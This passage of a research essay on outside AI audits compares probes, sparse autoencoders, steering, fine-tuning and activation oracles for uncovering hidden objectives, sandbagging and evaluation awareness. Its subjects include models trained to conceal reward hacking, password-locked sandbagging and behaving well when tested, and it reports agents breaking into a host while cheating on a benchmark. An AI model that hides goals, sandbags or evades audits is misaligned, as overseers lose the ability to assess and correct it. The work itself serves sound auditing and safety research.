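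A developer could easily let outside evaluators run the same steering tests as its own staff. It could offer a version of the model with the suppression switched on, which the evaluators would query like any other model. Almost no data would have to leave the secure environment, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the steering vector. The evaluators would still have to trust that the vector does what the developer claims, much as they would with a borrowed SAE.

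Apollo Research goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results. Evaluating models is also its business, so it would benefit from better access. But the concern is widespread. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and recommend secure access for independent third parties. The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

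### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

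Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It began with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.

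OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, which Tlaie and Farrell had called unfeasible a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each organisation in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add the lengths of those two organisations' pilots.

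| Evaluator | Host | Time | Work and access described | Activations | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Internal systems, without the architecture | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Planned evaluations and adversarial testing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
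| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Not disclosed | Promised, amount not disclosed |
| METR | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not disclosed | "Agreed" resources |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Review of internal alignment evaluations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
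| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Analysis of model internals during training | Yes | Not disclosed |

Of the four evaluators, only Goodfire clearly gets access to model internals. Its researchers have deep access to OpenAI's models, including internal signals during training, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. But Goodfire is the least like an auditor of the four. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. OpenAI had earlier discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic has invested $1 million in it. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

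Apollo Research asked for activations in May. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access it received in November includes code, datasets, training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. Activations aren't on that list, although OpenAI also promised "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which could cover them. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not to avoid looking bad. Any of those three reasons could apply to a request for activations.

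METR's position at Anthropic is also unclear. Activations reveal parts of the architecture, so if Anthropic applies its ban strictly, METR can't handle raw activations. It could still use an interface that accepts text and returns a probe's score.

The new arrangements give evaluators much more time and better publishing terms. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval and can publicly challenge any redactions. Apollo Research can explain what it could not examine, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. A list of SAE features might well count as confidential, so an evaluator might have to publish a conclusion without the supporting evidence.

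Neither company has clearly met the pledge of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

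Accenture's independence from Anthropic is also a concern. Anthropic pays the firm directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Non-profit evaluators would use their own funding.

### Does restricted access cause shallow methods?

Access limits which methods outside evaluators can use, because they can't train a probe on activations they can't reach. It is less clear whether they would use deeper methods if developers let them.

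Developers' internal work suggests that outside evaluators would learn more with deeper access. Anthropic's staff used probes and steering to study evaluation awareness, a problem that outside evaluators also want to investigate. Apollo Research used its ability to edit o3's reasoning to run an experiment that ordinary queries don't allow. But a developer's staff also have more time, more GPUs and colleagues who built the model, so comparing them with outsiders doesn't isolate the effect of access.

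Short deadlines are the strongest rival explanation. Brundage and colleagues write that time and resources "may be the most significant barrier to rigorous assessment", though they are discussing rigour in general, not interpretability. According to the earlier estimates, a probe or steering experiment takes minutes of computing once a model is running, so several fit into a week. Capturing the data for one SAE takes two and a half days on an eight-GPU machine, so if the first attempt fails, a second uses up the rest of the working week before anyone has labelled a feature.

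A one-week deadline can therefore explain why outsiders trained no SAEs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not why they trained no probes. The deadline is also partly a restriction on access, since the developer decides when the evaluation starts and when the model is released. Charnock and colleagues treat time as one of the three parts of access and note that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access.

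The lack of tools was probably a bigger obstacle before the UK institute published vLLM-Lens, because few evaluators could have adapted an inference server themselves. Evaluators still need the developer's permission to install the tool on a closed model.

Evaluators' staff skills vary widely. The UK institute built vLLM-Lens, so it has people who can do this work. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and access to activations might not change its methods much. Even OpenAI, which has its own interpretability researchers, brought in Goodfire for help with model internals. A small evaluator would probably find it even harder to recruit the right people.

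Evaluators might also prefer methods that need fewer resources. Open-weight models are the best place to check this, because no developer restricts access to them. The tool vLLM-Lens suits probes and steering much better than SAEs or transcoders, although its developers could have built it for any method. This suggests that some evaluators go beyond black-box testing when they can, but start with the white-box methods that need fewer resources.

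One plugin is weak evidence, because its existence doesn't show how often evaluators use it. Counting the methods used in published evaluations of open and closed models would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done this.

Evaluators may also be deliberately choosing methods that need few resources. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they find something worrying, the institute spends one or two weeks on manual work, then several weeks on expert testing if necessary. The paper lists question sets, agent tasks, expert red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, and it mentions fine-tuning but not interpretability. The institute was mostly studying dangerous capabilities at the time, and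 these methods make sense for that.

Such a scheme saves time as long as the quick tests flag the models that need further testing. A model that recognises the quick tests and behaves well during them would never reach the later tiers, so a sensible preference for quicker methods could keep an evaluator from using white-box methods on the models that most need them. The institute names false negatives in the lower tiers as an open problem.

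Restricted access looks like the main obstacle to using probes and steering. Both need little compute or time, the tools exist, and developers have already used them on their own models. The evidence that access is the main obstacle is weaker for SAEs. An evaluator who received activations would still need several weeks, a budget for GPUs and people who know how to interpret the features, and might reasonably choose a probe instead.

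The embedded evaluations could provide the best test so far of whether restricted access explains why evaluators rely on transcripts. Apollo Research has four months and a promise of compute, and has said it wants activations. It plans to publish two reports covering its methods and the questions it could not assess. If it receives activations and still relies on transcripts, restricted access can't have been the whole explanation. If OpenAI refuses to provide them, the reports should at least list the questions left open as a result.

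## What cheaper methods find and miss

An auditor who uses a probe because an SAE would take too long loses something only if the SAE would have found more. Some researchers have tested this by hiding a problem in a model and having people or AI agents look for it with different tools. Others have compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks with known answers.

### The search for a hidden objective

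Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this kind of test, called an auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal this. The model aimed for high scores in training without doing what its makers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools.

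Three successes out of four show that a blind audit can work, but they don't show that it requires an SAE. Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no activations. In user persona sampling, for example, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal information that the model doesn't reveal when it responds as the assistant.

The auditor's access to training data matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents audit the same model. They point out that their agents, unlike those in earlier work, could succeed without the training data that caused the problem. An outside auditor can't count on receiving such data, which an SAE may need to learn a planted bias.

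The game also contained no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it didn't measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners included such decoys. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The percentages in the table are the blue team's stated confidence that each model was a sandbagger, before and after the referee allowed the team to train the models.

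| Model | What the red team did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a much smaller model on most tasks unless it saw a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
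| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running linear probes. It found nothing odd in Cedar's transcripts and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to match the small model's next-token probabilities, so Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model.

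The probes picked out Cedar. The blue team had trained them on true and false statements that each model processed while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores.

The blue team had some reason not to trust the probes. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended. Maple also looked deceptive until, after the game, the researchers compared its scores with a larger and more varied set of ordinary chats. One probe failed a basic check on Oak because its scores didn't rise when the blue team told the model to sandbag.

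In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in the score, which exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but it would probably have worked, since later analysis found a gain of about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges. The method also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on difficult science questions.

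The most effective method in the game therefore needed permission to train the model but not access to its activations. Charnock and colleagues' middle access level, AL2, already allows this.

The blue team never tried SAEs, because training one for every model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers ran Goodfire's published SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B on Cedar and Oak, both modified versions of that model. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusals. But during the tests, the unmodified Llama's most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

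### AuditBench

One blue team and a handful of models are too small a sample to give reliable success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues got a larger sample by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour both through example conversations and through documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing.

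The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
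| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the variety of prompts, which a second language model wrote. Without that model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use a tool that it had to operate itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

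Tools that work on activations helped less. Five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Steering models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

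Much of conversation's advantage in these results may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours. Having the model continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, perhaps because those models could produce text similar to the documents. The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor doesn't know which group a real model would resemble.

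"Black-box" access here also includes more than most customers get. The best tool needs an interface that accepts raw text without chat formatting, which an evaluator might have to request.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The evidence favours linear probes when an auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a direct comparison at Google DeepMind in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

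The researchers trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on about 3,900 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. They had expected SAEs to do well on these new examples because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit coincidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new examples. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE features fit the training set but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

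The SAEs also seem to have discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC about 0.05 lower on the new examples than one trained on the original activations. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

One task could be a fluke, so the wider comparison by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is more convincing. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, from front-page headlines to logical entailment. To imitate a researcher who picks the best available tool, they went through these steps:

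1. Train probes with five standard methods, such as logistic regression, and with SAE features.
2. Pick whichever does best on a validation set.
3. Measure the winner on a separate test set.
4. Repeat without the SAE probes and compare the scores.

With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Including it did not improve results on average when labelled examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse on average when training data was mislabelled, and they often did worse when the kind of text changed. The SAEs had up to a million features, and their size made little difference.

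An auditor with a few hundred good labels therefore has little reason to capture billions of activations for the same job. Getting good labels can be the harder part. A reader can judge whether a prompt asks for something harmful, but can't be sure which of an untrusted model's answers are honest. The blue team in the sandbagging game had to train its probes on role-play, and their scores were much harder to interpret than those in Google DeepMind's test.

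### Looking for something unexpected

The main reason to train an SAE is to find problems that nobody has thought to train a probe for, and a comparison on labelled data does not test this. Smith and colleagues accept much of this argument. They remain interested in using SAEs to explore mysterious behaviour and cite the hidden-objective game as an example.

The team had a similar problem in its own project. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that an auditor can catch such flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest.

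AuditBench is a more direct test, because the agent didn't know which behaviour it was looking for. SAEs helped most on models that argue against AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with an SAE, whose active features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the text-only tools.

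In another case, the SAE produced a useful clue that the agent didn't use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human auditor or a stronger agent might have understood the clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with their tools.

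The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Goodfire had trained them on the original Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours, and because the agent saw only the features active on 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in a narrow situation might not have shown up. AuditBench is therefore better evidence against reusing an old SAE than against training a new one. Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging study trained an SAE on the model under audit, so they can't show what an auditor would gain from a full capture.

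A new SAE might still miss many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ, but the result makes it risky to treat an SAE's features as a complete list. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that some future kind of SAE could prove useful even if current ones don't.

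### Descriptions in words

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders may be the stronger challenge to SAEs, because they can also find things nobody suspected, and an auditor can read their output directly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In a third task, identifying which gender a model assumed its user to be, the oracle also beat the best earlier activation method, which was based on SAEs. However, a text-only method did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

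An oracle still depends partly on the auditor's suspicions, because someone has to ask it a question. Its answers also come with no indication of how reliable they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating this, again with secret words. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the most correct answers and best separated right answers from wrong ones on all four oracles tested. So an auditor who has a suspicion to test still gets more reliable results.

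Researchers can use a natural language autoencoder without first deciding what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Reading the transcripts revealed the wrong language but not the cause. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's staff to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

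The method also helped agents audit Marks and colleagues' model. Noqta reports that the agents found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% with the other methods, and Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) gives the same range. That is a large relative improvement, but the audits still failed more than eight times in ten, so they offer little reassurance. The agents' results aren't comparable with those of the three successful human teams, which had different tools and conditions.

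The descriptions sometimes invent details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for example, one might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training doesn't make such errors rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor should probably treat a single description as a lead to check.

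The tool may also have to work on a model it wasn't trained for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training a new tool for each modified copy of a model would cost more than the audit. The paper applied existing tools, unchanged, to twelve models fine-tuned to hide a word. The tools' descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the model. A tool made for the original model can therefore still reveal something that fine-tuning added.

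The usual objection to these tools is that they may only be paraphrasing the text. If a model hints at "moon" by mentioning tides and night skies, a tool could produce the word from those hints alone. An auditor can check for this by giving an ordinary language model the same transcript and asking it to guess the word.

A tool can also miss something that the model represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who borrows an oracle from a developer should therefore test it, like a borrowed SAE, on a concept that the model certainly represents.

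### Little data and little understanding

People who call an audit shallow may mean that it moved little data, or that the auditor learned little about why the model behaves as it does. In these experiments, the amount of data moved was a poor guide to what the auditors learned.

Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer per task revealed abilities that 160 hours of work had missed. Steering also needs little data, and it can show that an internal direction affects behaviour. Listing an SAE's active features can't show this, even if the SAE is very large.

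Using an SAE also takes much less compute and data than training one. If AuditBench's 50 prompts had 200 tokens each, the agent's SAE processed only about 164 megabytes of activations. Goodfire had already captured the much larger set of activations needed for training. The agent still learned little from the SAE's features because it lacked a strategy for using them.

Talking to a model often shows what it does but not why. That may be enough to decide whether to release the model, but the cause matters more to someone who has to fix it, as with the Russian replies. Conversation also can't reveal a belief that never affects the text. Dubach reports that Anthropic's autoencoder found signs of evaluation awareness in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues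 found that the signs became rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic, as they should if the tool is measuring something real.

### Which questions need broad capture

The table matches common audit questions to the method that these experiments suggest trying first. The amounts of data follow the earlier estimates.

| Question | Method to try first | Activations needed | Main weakness |
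|---|---|---|---|
| Does a transcript show something the auditor can already describe, such as lying? | Linear probe | A few hundred, with labels | A model's style can set it off |
| Does the model behave better because it notices a test? | Steering | A few hundred | Can disturb unrelated behaviour |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on a correct answer | None | Harmless models can improve too |
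| Does the model have a bad habit that nobody has listed? | Conversation with many varied prompts | None | Misses well-concealed habits |
| What is the model taking into account without writing it down? | Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Few to use one, many more to train one | Invents details |
| Which concepts does a layer represent, including rare ones? | SAE | Billions | Incomplete and slow to interpret |
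| How do features in one layer lead to features in the next? | Transcoders | Billions, from many layers | Very large and mostly tested on small models |

Only the last two questions need broad capture. They are closer to research than to a typical audit, but an auditor may get to them after finding a problem with the quicker methods and failing to explain it. An auditor who expects to examine the same model many times could justify training an SAE, which only has to be done once, more easily than an auditor with a single week.

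The ranking could change for real problems in the strongest models. Apart from Anthropic's studies of its own models, nearly all this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted in open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour by fine-tuning tends to change a small and fairly readable part of the model. A problem that developed gradually during training might therefore be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may recover hidden abilities more easily from models like Cedar than from a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

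No method in the table reliably finds a secret trigger that the auditor's text doesn't contain. Even three billion tokens of ordinary text almost certainly wouldn't include a random password like Cedar's, so an SAE trained on them would have no examples of it to learn from.
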